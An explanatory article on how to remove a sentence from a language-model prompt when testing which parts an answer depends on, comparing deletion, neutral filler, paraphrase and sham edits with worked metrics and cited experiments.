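# Deletion, Filler or Paraphrase: What to Put in Place of a Sentence Removed from a Prompt

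## What does it mean to remove a sentence from a prompt as a test?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, which may hold instructions, documents and a question, and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It builds its answer by picking tokens from those probabilities, one after another. Prompts can run to many pages, and people who rely on an answer may want to know which parts of the prompt it depended on. For example, they may ask whether a clinical summary draws on the lab report, or whether a diagnosis changes with the patient's gender. A common test is to remove part of the prompt, run the model again and compare the results.

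Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that agree in every circumstance except one and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. They found 26 methods that explain machine-learning models by removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they turn the measurements into a score. For prompts, researchers have fairly settled ways to measure and to score. Removal is the hard part, because a prompt is running text and something always takes the removed sentence's place, even if it is only the next sentence.

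### The experiment and its measures

Suppose a shop uses a model as an assistant that decides on refunds. One prompt reads:

> Decide whether to refund this order. Reply "approve" or "refuse". The customer bought a jacket twelve days ago and wants the money back. The parcel arrived on a Tuesday. The customer has returned nine items this year. This pattern falls under section 4 of the returns policy.

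The assistant replies "refuse", and the shop wants to know whether the sentence about the nine returns influenced that reply. That sentence is the *target sentence*. An *ablation* is any edit meant to remove the target sentence's contribution, followed by a comparison of the model's outputs with and without the edit. If the output changes for any reason, the result is an *apparent dependence*.

A researcher can make the comparison in two ways. The first is to have the model answer the edited prompt and check whether the answer is still "refuse". The second is to append the original answer to the edited prompt and measure the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens. The second method detects shifts too small to change the answer. It also avoids the randomness of sampling, which can make a model give different answers to the same prompt.

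Most of the literature uses one or more of three measures. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example for calculating them, in which the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.95 before the edit and 0.85 after it.

The *drop in log-probability* of the original answer is the logarithm of its probability under the full prompt minus the logarithm under the edited one. With natural logarithms:

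ln 0.95 − ln 0.85 = 0.11

A positive value means that the edit made the original answer less probable, a negative value that it made it more probable.

The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the model's answer changes after the edit. If 30 answers out of 200 change:

30 / 200 = 15%

The case of Yang and colleagues adds nothing to this count, since "yes" is still the likelier answer at 0.85.

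The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares the two whole probability distributions, here called P (full prompt) and Q (edited prompt), by way of their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums P(k) · log₂(P(k)/M(k)) over the possible answers k. In the example P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10), so:

½ × 0.024 + ½ × 0.018 = 0.021

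If a fair coin decides which of the two prompts the model gets, the divergence is the information, in bits, that the model's answer alone gives about how the coin fell. It ranges from 0, when the answer reveals nothing about which prompt was used, to 1, when the answer identifies the prompt with certainty. Some papers, including *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026), use natural logarithms, which makes the maximum ln 2, about 0.69.

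The measures can disagree about which of two edits mattered more. Put a second case, in which "yes" falls from 0.55 to 0.45, beside the first:

| Probability of "yes", before → after | Log-probability drop | Does the answer flip? | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.11 | no | 0.021 |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.20 | yes | 0.007 |

Both edits moved the probability by ten points. Only the second changed the decision, but its divergence is a third of the first's. Someone auditing refunds may care only about flips, since customers experience the decision. But flips are a poor way to detect whether an edit has any influence. In simulations where Yang and colleagues set the size of the effect themselves, the Jensen-Shannon divergence picked up moderate effects that the flip rate mostly missed. However, the divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an edit favours "approve"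 or "refuse", and calculating it requires the model's probabilities, which some companies do not release.

### Leave-one-out scoring

A researcher who does not have one suspect sentence in mind can run the same experiment on every sentence in turn. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the resulting *leave-one-out* score for sentence i as

score(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sentence i)

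where R is the model's original response, Q the question and C the context, meaning the documents or facts supplied along with it. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Take a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 under the full context, which multiply to 0.36. If removing sentence i lowers the middle one to 0.4, the product falls to 0.18, and the score is ln(0.36 / 0.18) = 0.69. A context of 50 sentences takes 51 runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each removal. Liu and colleagues spend most of their paper on making that cheaper, by reusing computation and by letting a smaller model stand in for the large one.

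In language processing, the idea goes back at least to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased single words from film reviews and recorded how the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label changed. Some words got negative scores, meaning the classifier did better without them, such as "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". These scores measure whether a word helps or hurts accuracy, because they are based on the correct label. The formula above instead scores sentences against the model's actual output, whether or not it was correct.

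That shift matters in *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which gave the field its present vocabulary. *ContextCite* named the task *context attribution* and distinguished the sources that cause a model to make a statement from the sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and reports something false, no source supports the claim, but removing the misread sentence should still make the claim less probable. Their method removes random subsets of sentences and fits a simple linear model to the results. They used leave-one-out as a baseline. They removed a sentence by deleting its tokens, and noted in a footnote that this was a design choice, with a placeholder as the alternative.

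Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge attribution methods partly by how far the response's log-probability falls when the top-ranked sentences are deleted. When only one sentence is deleted, no method can score higher than leave-one-out, because it computes exactly that fall. So if deletion disturbs the output for reasons unrelated to a sentence's content, methods will also score higher for picking sentences whose deletion causes that disturbance.

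Leave-one-out is widely used in 2026. *Cited but Unused* (2026) calls the drop in likelihood after removal the dominant approach to context attribution. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies it to the record of an AI agent's earlier steps to find which step led to a later action. It divides the score by the number of tokens so that long outputs do not score higher just for being long. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) applies leave-one-out to single words and drops the sign, on the ground that a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the word. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence at a time but replace the log-probability drop with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, summed over the tokens of the response.

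Papers that report leave-one-out scores also differ in how they remove part of the prompt. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that, under a smoothness assumption about the model, the number of runs needed to estimate the scores of all tokens does not grow with the length of the prompt. In their experiments, they leave the text intact and turn down the model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens) to the token being tested. They remark that the field has no agreed way of doing this.

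### Three questions behind one score

Suppose the target sentence in the refund prompt scores high, meaning that "refuse" becomes much less probable without it. We could be running the test to answer any of three questions, and we can't tell from the score which one we have answered.

- Does the model use the information? If so, the decision depends on the fact that this customer has sent back nine items, however the prompt expresses it.
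- Does the model react to this wording? Perhaps "returned" next to "returns policy" tips the balance, and "sent back" would not.
- Does the model react to any text being there? Perhaps eight words of any kind between the Tuesday delivery and "This pattern" would have kept the answer at "refuse".

Most people who run the test want to measure the effect of the information in the removed sentence, and methods often assume that it does this. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) converts leave-one-out scores into shares of the total. It counts a passage with at least an average share as support from the context, and anything below that as the model's prior knowledge. These labels depend on the assumption that a drop in probability reflects lost information.

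An experiment in *CUE-R* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It used 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents, and removed, replaced or duplicated one piece of evidence. Removal cut the share of correct answers by 30 percentage points and replacement by 31.5. Duplication did not change the share, as expected, since the prompt already contained the passage. But duplication did cause a statistically significant change in how the model used its evidence, and the size of that change varied with the copy's position. Text that adds no information can evidently change a model's behaviour, at least on a finer measure than accuracy.

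Other versions of the prompt help to tell the questions apart. In the refund example they read:

| Version | What stands in the target sentence's place |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | The customer has returned nine items this year. |
| Deletion | Nothing. "This pattern" now follows "The parcel arrived on a Tuesday." |
| Filler | The office has repainted its walls this year. |
| Paraphrase | Since January, this shopper has sent back nine purchases. |
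| Information-removing rewrite | The customer has returned some items this year. |

*Deletion* removes the target sentence without replacing it, which shortens the prompt. *Filler* is text meant to carry no information relevant to the answer. The line about the walls is filler with eight words, the same number as the target sentence. A *paraphrase* restates the target sentence in other words and is meant to preserve its information, so it helps test whether the wording matters. An *information-removing rewrite* keeps the target sentence's topic and form but drops the fact under test.

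To write that last version, the researcher has to specify which fact to remove. Changing "nine" to "some" removes the number but keeps the information that the customer returns things. If the shop wants to know whether any history of returns counts against a customer, this rewrite removes too little.

A *sham edit* serves as a control. It makes the same kind of change to a sentence that should not matter, such as deleting the line about Tuesday. If the answer changes then too, the change after deleting the target sentence is much weaker evidence that the target sentence matters.

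### Why every edit is a compound treatment

Each of these versions differs from the full prompt in more than one circumstance, so none meets Mill's condition. Deleting the target sentence removes the mention of nine returns, shortens the prompt, and leaves "This pattern" referring to a Tuesday. The filler restores the length but adds a detail about office walls to a prompt about a refund. The paraphrase replaces "customer" with "shopper", which may sound more casual. Even the one-word rewrite introduces "some", which suggests a good many returns when "This pattern" follows it.

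An edit of this kind is a *compound treatment*. It changes several things at once, so we can't attribute its effect to any one of them. The term comes from epidemiology. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele, 2011) applies it to treatments that can be carried out in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity". Diet, exercise and surgery can each prevent obesity, but they differ in their other effects on health, so "the effect of preventing obesity" is not a single quantity until we specify the method.

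Yang and colleagues apply the argument to prompts. A model receives a fact only as words, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. An edit can be specified down to the single token and still have an indefinite effect on how the model reads the prompt, because the grammar, vocabulary and token statistics change along with the fact. Statisticians who estimate the effects of texts on human readers face the same difficulty. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, observe that texts "vary along many dimensions at once", and their proofs have to assume that the treatment has no hidden versions. Prompt edits routinely break that assumption. Bouke, who scores sentences by removing passages, notes that removal also shortens the context and moves the later tokens. He therefore treats his score as a matter of degree and does not use it to test whether an answer is strictly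 independent of a passage.

For the refund assistant, "the effect of the nine returns" is undefined until someone specifies what the nine returns are compared with. Comparing them with "some items" measures what the number adds. Deleting the mention of returns measures something else, and its absence from a customer's file may suggest a clean record. Yang and colleagues list three solutions from causal inference. A researcher can narrow the edit until its possible versions no longer differ in effect, vary the wording and check that the effect holds, or accept an average over versions. They use a form of the third, comparing each targeted edit with a harmless rewording of similar size. On medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers, and paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%.

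## What else changes when the sentence is deleted?

Deletion puts no new words into the prompt, which makes it look like the cleanest way to take a sentence away. In the refund example it leaves this:

> Decide whether to refund this order. Reply "approve" or "refuse". The customer bought a jacket twelve days ago and wants the money back. The parcel arrived on a Tuesday. This pattern falls under section 4 of the returns policy.

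Deleting the sentence removes the nine returns and whatever "This pattern" referred to. It also shortens the prompt from 47 words to 39 and moves the jacket eight words closer to the start of the answer. These side effects don't all change the probability of "refuse" in the same direction.

### Length and distance

In most current models, the attention mechanism divides a fixed total of weight among the tokens read so far. Deleting a sentence shifts its share to the remaining tokens, so any other text in the prompt for or against a refund can have slightly more influence.

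Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt, and shorter prompts tend to be easier. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, fine-tuned a small model on 22 tasks over collections of documents and lengthened the collections from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks that can be solved in a single pass through the documents, and from 0.85 to 0.51 on tasks that require comparing documents with one another. Deleting one sentence is a far smaller change, and experiments that pad prompts with neutral text measure the effect of length more directly, but these results suggest the direction of the effect. If the original answer was correct and rested partly on other facts, shortening the prompt makes those facts easier to use, which supports the answer and hides some of its dependence on the target sentence. If the original answer was a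 mistake caused by the crowded prompt, shortening may correct it, and the test then shows an apparent dependence on a sentence whose content played no part.

Deletion also changes the distance between two tokens, but only when they lie on opposite sides of the cut. If the deleted sentence is n tokens long, a token before the cut that was d tokens from the answer is now d − n tokens from it. How much this could matter depends on how influence falls off with distance. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) measures this in ten collections of written and spoken text. Barenholtz took a stretch of 30 tokens from the middle of each document, gave a model more and more of the preceding text, up to 1,024 tokens, and recorded how much each extension improved its prediction of the stretch. He then subtracted the improvement from the same words in scrambled order.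 The remainder fell off roughly as 1/d.

Under such a law, moving a token from distance d to distance d − n multiplies its influence by d / (d − n). In the refund prompt, the word "twelve" stands 32 words before the answer, and 24 words before it after the deletion:

32 / 24 = 1.33

It would gain a third. For a word a thousand words back, the same deletion gives 1,000 / 992, a gain of less than 1%. These figures are rough guides at best, because the law describes distances in text as writers wrote it, and here an experimenter has shortened them. They do suggest that the shift matters mainly in short prompts or near the answer. The direction of its effect depends on the earlier text. If the shop accepts returns within two weeks, "twelve days" favours approval, and bringing it closer exaggerates the effect of removing the mention of the nine returns. If the customer had bought the jacket three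 months ago, the same shift would favour refusal and hide some of the effect.

### The seam and the lost reference

Deleting a sentence joins two sentences that weren't written to be adjacent. Barenholtz compared intact text with the same sentences in random order and found that the harm to prediction came mostly from disorder in the nearest 100 tokens, while the sentences' content still helped from much further back. So the break left by a deletion may well matter if it comes just before the answer, but probably doesn't if it comes several pages earlier. Where it matters, it tends to make the answer appear to depend on the deleted sentence. An abrupt jump can make the original answer less probable regardless of what that sentence contained. The newly adjacent sentences can also suggest a new meaning, as when a Tuesday delivery becomes the "pattern" that falls under section 4.

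A reference without its antecedent is harder to deal with, because it can make the measured dependence too high or too low. "This pattern falls under section 4" only bears on the refund if the model knows what the pattern is. Deleting the target sentence therefore disables the policy sentence as well, and the score measures the effect of losing both. This creates or inflates an apparent dependence on the target sentence. But the words "This pattern" still imply that the customer did something the returns policy covers, so a model could infer a history of returns and keep refusing. Information from the target sentence that survives an ablation, in the rest of the prompt or in a replacement, is called *leakage*, and it hides dependence.

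### How much one missing sentence usually matters

Barenholtz also ran the leave-one-out test on ordinary prose with no question attached. He used 20 works of English fiction and 20 English TED talks, and removed one sentence at a time from the 1,024 tokens before a target passage in each. He then measured the change in *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which rises as predictions get worse.

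When the removed sentence was within 32 tokens of the target, about 90% of removals made the prediction worse. Beyond 500 tokens, 55 to 60% did, compared with the 50% expected if removals improved or worsened the prediction at random. We therefore learn very little about a distant sentence from its leave-one-out score being positive, and more from comparing the size of that score with the scores of other sentences at a similar distance.

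The five most influential sentences in a document accounted for 30 to 51% of the total positive influence, mostly because they were close to the target. When Barenholtz compared only sentences at exactly the same distance from the target, a sentence's position in the passage made no difference in the TED talks. In fiction, the first one or two sentences scored about 0.05 higher than expected, roughly a tenth of an average sentence's contribution. He suggests that these sentences introduce people and things that later sentences keep mentioning.

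If so, cutting an introduction does little harm on average, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who tests by deletion. But a story usually mentions its characters repeatedly, so a model can pick up from later mentions what it missed at the start. "This pattern", however, has only one antecedent, and the policy sentence makes little sense without it. Barenholtz's experiment also had no control edit. A sentence's content and the break left by deleting it should both matter most close to the target, so his high scores for nearby sentences may reflect both.

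### A sham deletion on HybridQA

A sham deletion helps to separate the two. Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used one in an experiment with whole passages in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* Their questions come from HybridQA, a dataset that pairs tables with Wikipedia passages linked from the table cells. They kept questions whose answer appears in one linked passage and nowhere in the table. To test the effect of removing that passage, they ran each of 64 items through Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview three times per version of the prompt.

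One version was intact, and another lacked only the relevant passage. Fifty-nine of the items also had a sham version, which kept the relevant passage but lacked a different one. To make the sham, Vohra and colleagues removed the passage closest in length to the relevant one among those that did not contain the answer.

| Version of the prompt | Items | Calls, of which failed | Items correct in at least two of three runs |
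|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 64 | 192, 13 failed | 63 |
| Relevant passage deleted | 64 | 192, 8 failed | 9 |
| Passage of similar length deleted | 59 | 177, 3 failed | 57 |

Their main measure was exact match, the share of answers that agree with the reference answer. Deleting the relevant passage lowered it by 77.6 points (95% interval 68.8 to 85.4). After the sham deletion, which removed the other passage, exact match was 4.0 points higher than with the intact prompt, but the interval of −1.1 to 9.0 is also consistent with no difference. On the 59 items with both deletions, exact match was 96.0% after the sham deletion and 14.7% after the relevant passage was deleted.

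The failed calls probably explain the odd sign of the −4.0. Vohra and colleagues scored a failed call as a wrong answer, and 6.8% of the intact calls failed, against 1.7% of the sham calls. That gap of about five points is enough by itself to produce the −4.0. It is far too small to overturn the main result, because removing the relevant passage would still have lowered the score by at least 73.4 points even if the failures had fallen in the least favourable way.

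The sham deletion rules out the possibility that the model failed just because its prompt had lost a passage of that length. Both deletions shortened the prompt by a similar amount, moved later text forward and joined two passages that had been separate. If those changes had caused the 77.6-point drop, the sham should have caused a similar one. Exact match is a coarse measure, though, so the sham may have shifted probabilities without changing any answers.

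Vohra and colleagues matched the two deletions on length but not on position, which Barenholtz's results suggest can matter. They didn't need to match them on lost references, because encyclopaedia passages, unlike sentences in running text, seldom refer back to one another. In the refund prompt, deleting the line about Tuesday as a sham leaves "This pattern" still referring to the nine returns. The answer might stay at "refuse", which would look reassuring even though the sham doesn't break a reference as the deletion we care about does. A better match would delete a harmless sentence that a later sentence refers to. If the prompt went on "That day was a public holiday", deleting the Tuesday line would leave "That day" with nothing to refer to, in much the same way.

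#### What the selection of the 64 items prevents

Vohra and colleagues picked these items because, in two earlier comparisons, the model had answered every one correctly with the relevant passage and incorrectly without it. This leaves out questions that the model can answer from memory or from another passage, or gets wrong either way. The 77.6 points therefore don't measure how much the model relies on relevant passages in general, or even across HybridQA, and Vohra and colleagues limit the claim to their cohort.

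In their broader comparisons, which used 200 to 903 pairs of recorded prompts, exact match was 28.6 to 31.0 points higher for the prompt that contained the relevant passage than for the one that did not. These figures have problems too, because the paired prompts also differed in their other passages, in length and in order, but they are well under half of the figure for the selected items.

Fresh runs were necessary because an item can land in such a selection partly by luck. Without the passage, the model now answered nine of the 64 items correctly in at least two of three runs, although it had failed them under the same condition before. The selection may also make the sham deletion look more harmless than it is. When an answer depends on one passage, the others are unlikely to matter much, so we can't assume that deleting an irrelevant passage would be as harmless for harder questions.

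### Do models notice that something is missing?

A model might also notice the gap and treat the prompt as damaged or incomplete. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested how readily models notice missing text. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, showed models the original and shortened versions together, and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model lists with the share of its listed lines that are actually missing.

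Across 14 models, the best average was 71.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, and the lowest was 14.7%. Code changes were the hardest, with no model above 40%. The task was much easier when Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of deleting lines, and the three models they tried reached about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. When lines were deleted, models did worse if fewer were missing, which is closer to deleting a single sentence from a prompt.

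Fu and colleagues suspected that attention was to blame. It works by matching against tokens that are present, and a gap has no tokens. To test this, they put a placeholder wherever a line had been, either ten underscores or a tag with the words "missing line":

| Average F1 score | Nothing in the gap | Underscores | "Missing line" tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
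| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The tag added between 16 and 22 points. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a placeholder also shows the model exactly where to look. Either way, replacing the target sentence with a visible marker in an ablation makes the removal much more conspicuous than plain deletion does, so a researcher who uses one may measure the model's reaction to the marker.

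Newer models still detect omissions less reliably than insertions. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on both tasks, using contracts, code changes and long sets of maths problems. All three models scored near the ceiling on insertions in code, but the paper describes the detection of deletions as "far from ceiling". On the contracts, extended reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 but mostly failed to help Gemini.

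The gap may be even wider when the model has no original to compare line by line. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models check clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation. They measured how often a model scored a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight setups, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omitted ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review answer keys. The largest model found 37.5% of the omissions, and the two smaller ones found 10 to 15%. But the largest also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every key that was already complete.

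In an ablation the model has even less evidence of a cut, because it sees only the shortened prompt. It will seldom notice a clean deletion unless it leaves a visible trace, such as a numbered list that skips from 2 to 4 or a "This pattern" with no pattern before it. However, these experiments test whether models can report a gap, and one they can't report may still change their answers. In the refund prompt, for example, the deletion moves the jacket eight words closer to the answer whether or not the model detects it.

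### The case for deletion

Every replacement for the target sentence adds content that someone has to choose. Deletion adds nothing, and once the researcher has settled on the sentence, there is only one way to delete it, so two laboratories running the same test get the same prompt. The result is also often a text that somebody could have written. Plenty of refund requests come with no note about earlier returns, and a model that handles such requests will have seen many like them. When a search system supplies the passages, deleting one reproduces a real event, since search systems do miss passages. If we want to know what the model would answer in that case, the prompt should be shorter, and we don't need to correct for its length.

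How often the shortened text reads naturally depends on the material. To build their benchmark, Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a chosen fact from clinical notes and had a panel of models check the results. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed. Most of the others failed because the note no longer read naturally or because the fact still appeared elsewhere in it, a redundancy that also defeats other ablations. When they allowed a trace of the fact to remain, 114 of 151 attempts passed.

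Deletion works best on units that stand on their own, such as retrieved passages, list items or separate records. In connected prose, it helps to read the whole edited prompt before running it. In the refund assistant's prompt, "This pattern" no longer refers to anything. The shop could also delete the policy sentence, which would leave an ordinary request about a jacket, but the score would then measure the effect of the nine returns and section 4 together.

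## What does neutral filler add to the prompt?

Filler reverses some of the side effects of deletion. When the line about the office walls replaces the sentence about the nine returns, the refund prompt again has 47 words, and "twelve" is again 32 words before the answer. The number of sentences also stays the same, which matters if a prompt numbers its sentences or refers to "the line above". Ideally, the prompt would lose only the information about the returns, so any change in the answer would result from that loss.

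But the prompt now ends with "The office has repainted its walls this year. This pattern falls under section 4 of the returns policy." "This pattern" now refers to the repainting, whereas after deletion it referred to a Tuesday. It's hard to predict whether that change favours "approve" or "refuse".

### Why no text is empty

Even filler that no later sentence refers to has some effect, because the model has to process it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share of attention that goes to the piece of evidence the model needs as

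a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(s_j))

where s* is the score the attention mechanism gives the evidence and the s_j are the scores of all the other tokens. An exponential is never zero, so every added token takes something. Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 5, among 40 others that score 0. Since exp(5) is 148.4, its share is

148.4 / (148.4 + 40) = 0.79

Eight filler tokens that also score 0 lower the share to 0.76. If one of the eight scores 5 because it matches the attention query, the share drops to 0.43. A filler's effect on the share therefore depends much more on its content than on its length.

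Filler can also reduce the support for an answer when it offers no rival to it. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put short texts in front of a question and measured the change in the *logit* of the correct answer, the raw score that the model then converts into a probability. Their running example is "The capital of Germany is":

| Text placed before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
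|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If all other logits stayed the same, a change of −2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a tenth. The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit for "Berlin" nearly as much as the false claim about Munich did. This is only one example, and its prompt is very short. One odd sentence among six in a refund request would presumably have less effect. But Kukreja and colleagues also found losses across five open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, both with irrelevant sentences of about 12 tokens and with Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100.

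Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the loss to a small group of attention heads, units that each carry out one pattern of attention. The model's internal representation of Germany changed little when they added an irrelevant text, but these heads moved some of their attention from the question to the added text. The heads then promoted words from that text and contributed less to "Berlin", mainly because they drew less from the question. When the researchers stopped about ten such heads from reading the added text, the models regained on average 57% of the accuracy they had lost on four other tasks.

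In an ablation, this kind of loss looks the same as dependence on the target sentence. If "refuse" becomes less probable when a sentence about walls replaces the target sentence, the sentence about walls may have caused part of the drop.

### Kinds of filler

Researchers have used at least five kinds. In the refund prompt they might look like this:

| Kind | In place of the nine returns | What it brings with it |
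|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | A run of blank characters | A gap that ordinary prose rarely contains |
| Stock phrase | "Not applicable.", repeated to length | Repetition, and the suggestion of an empty form |
| Random words | "Lamp cotton river seven under basket slowly north." | Broken grammar |
| Unrelated true sentence | "The office has repainted its walls this year." | A new topic that later words can refer to |
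| Text from another item | "The customer has returned nothing in five years." | Information about the very thing under test |

Whitespace, repetition and random words have little meaning, but they easily produce an *off-distribution input*, one unlike those the model was trained on. The model may then respond to the unusual input rather than to the missing information. An unrelated sentence reads more naturally, but it has more content that could interfere. Yang and colleagues used a fixed unrelated sentence as one of their baselines.

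*VeriWorld* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared repetitive and natural filler in a task where models stack objects in a simulated room, working from a written description of the scene. The researchers added 750 words to the description, either repeated filler or coherent prose about something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 20 scenes with either the plain description or the added prose, but in only 7 with the repeated filler. None of the other nine models did worse with the repeated filler. Runs with either filler allowed six rounds of actions instead of eight, so the lower limit can't explain the gap between the two fillers.

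A filler that is neutral for one model may not be neutral for another. A researcher who had tested Sonnet only with repeated text would have concluded that long prompts ruin its performance, but the same filler appeared harmless in every other model tested.

A filler can also shift a measurement without overturning the result. *Rift* (2026) compares a model's internal states when a prompt tells it to lie and when it answers honestly. The measure is roughly how many independent directions those states span, which rises with the length of the prompt. Since the lying prompts were longer, the experiment padded the honest ones with repeated "Note:" tokens, which the paper describes as free of semantic content. The honest value rose from 0.160 to 0.179, against 0.238 for lying. The two kinds of prompt remained perfectly separable, so the main finding survives. But the padding closed about a quarter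 of the gap:

(0.179 − 0.160) / (0.238 − 0.160) = 0.24

With only one filler, we can't tell how much of that quarter comes from the added length and how much from the repeated "Note:".

Fluent filler did less harm in at least one setting. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) gave six models short written solutions to school maths problems and padded some of the solutions with fluent sentences that contained no reasoning. The padding barely changed accuracy on any of the models. Accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with solutions of similar length that had real content than with the padded ones. However, a worked solution largely determines the answer, so filler was unlikely to do much harm in this test.

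### Is it the length that hurts?

The main argument for filler is that prompt length affects answers, so a fair comparison must hold it constant. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) offer the strongest support for this effect in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the evidence and the question in four kinds of short problem: school maths, exam questions, coding tasks and sums of a few listed numbers.

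Du and colleagues first inserted essays and checked that the models could still find the evidence by asking them to recite it word for word. With about 30,000 tokens in total, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Because the essays' content might distract a model, the researchers then replaced the essays with whitespace. Llama and Mistral, the two open models, still lost at least 7 points at 30,000 tokens on every task, and Llama lost 48 on the sums. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points when the whitespace came before the evidence, so that the evidence and the question stayed together.

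Lastly, Du and colleagues *masked* the inserted tokens, so that the model could not attend to them but they still took up positions in the input. At 30,000 masked tokens, both open models lost at least 7.9 points on every task. Llama lost 50 points on coding, compared with 19.4 when the filler was visible whitespace. They concluded that "the sheer length of the input alone can hurt LLM performance".

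Added whitespace mostly harmed the commercial models less. GPT-4o got every sum right, and Gemini 2.0 improved on the maths problems. But a Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions with 30,000 whitespace tokens. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so slightly worse reasoning can't explain the drop. The model may often have failed to choose an option, as in an example from Du and colleagues where a model given 25,000 spaces responds that a simple equation is unsolvable.

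#### Liu's retrieval test

Liu tested the same claim with ordinary visible text. Each prompt contains one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." and ends by asking for the code of the river. Liu measured the probability of the correct code in four versions of each prompt. One version contains nothing else. The other three have the same total length, with the statement in the same place, and differ in what surrounds it:

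- neutral text, which was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence;
- competing statements in the same form ("The secret code of the ... is ..."), with the noun picked at random from a list of 51;
- neutral text that the model cannot attend to, masked as in the experiment of Du and colleagues.

The test covered five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens. The losses are median drops in log-probability relative to the short prompt, with random numbers as the neutral text. The accuracies span all three neutral texts.

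| What surrounds the statement | Median loss | Share of the original probability left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, visible | 0.004 | 99.6% | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Neutral text, masked | 1.20 | 30% | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Competing statements | 4.76 | 0.9% | 0.11 to 0.21 (8,000 to 32,000 tokens) |

Adding tens of thousands of neutral tokens barely reduced this model's performance. The same was true of three of the other models up to 4,000 tokens, but OLMo-2-1B lost 0.57 with 2,048 tokens of neutral text, though its accuracy was still 0.91.

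The competing statements lowered accuracy mainly by contradicting the target sentence. Their nouns came from a short list, so some statements gave the river a second code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, where Liu could separate the cases, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without such a contradiction and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, and those of 32,768 contained about 50 on average. The accuracies of 0.11 to 0.21 therefore come from prompts with many contradictions, and Liu has no measurements for long prompts whose statements merely look alike. A filler that copies the target sentence's form appears fairly safe, as long as it doesn't give a different answer to the same question.

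The loss tracked attention more closely than it tracked length. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a* explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8%. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so this is a correlation, but it is what we would expect from the formula for a*.

The result for masked text fits the claim about length alone least well. When the neutral text was random numbers, hiding them from the model lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving them visible did not lower it. Liu's explanation is that masking creates a long jump in the position numbers, which never occurs in training. If so, masked text is an off-distribution input, and a test that uses it measures the effect of the jump as well as that of length. The effect was much smaller on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

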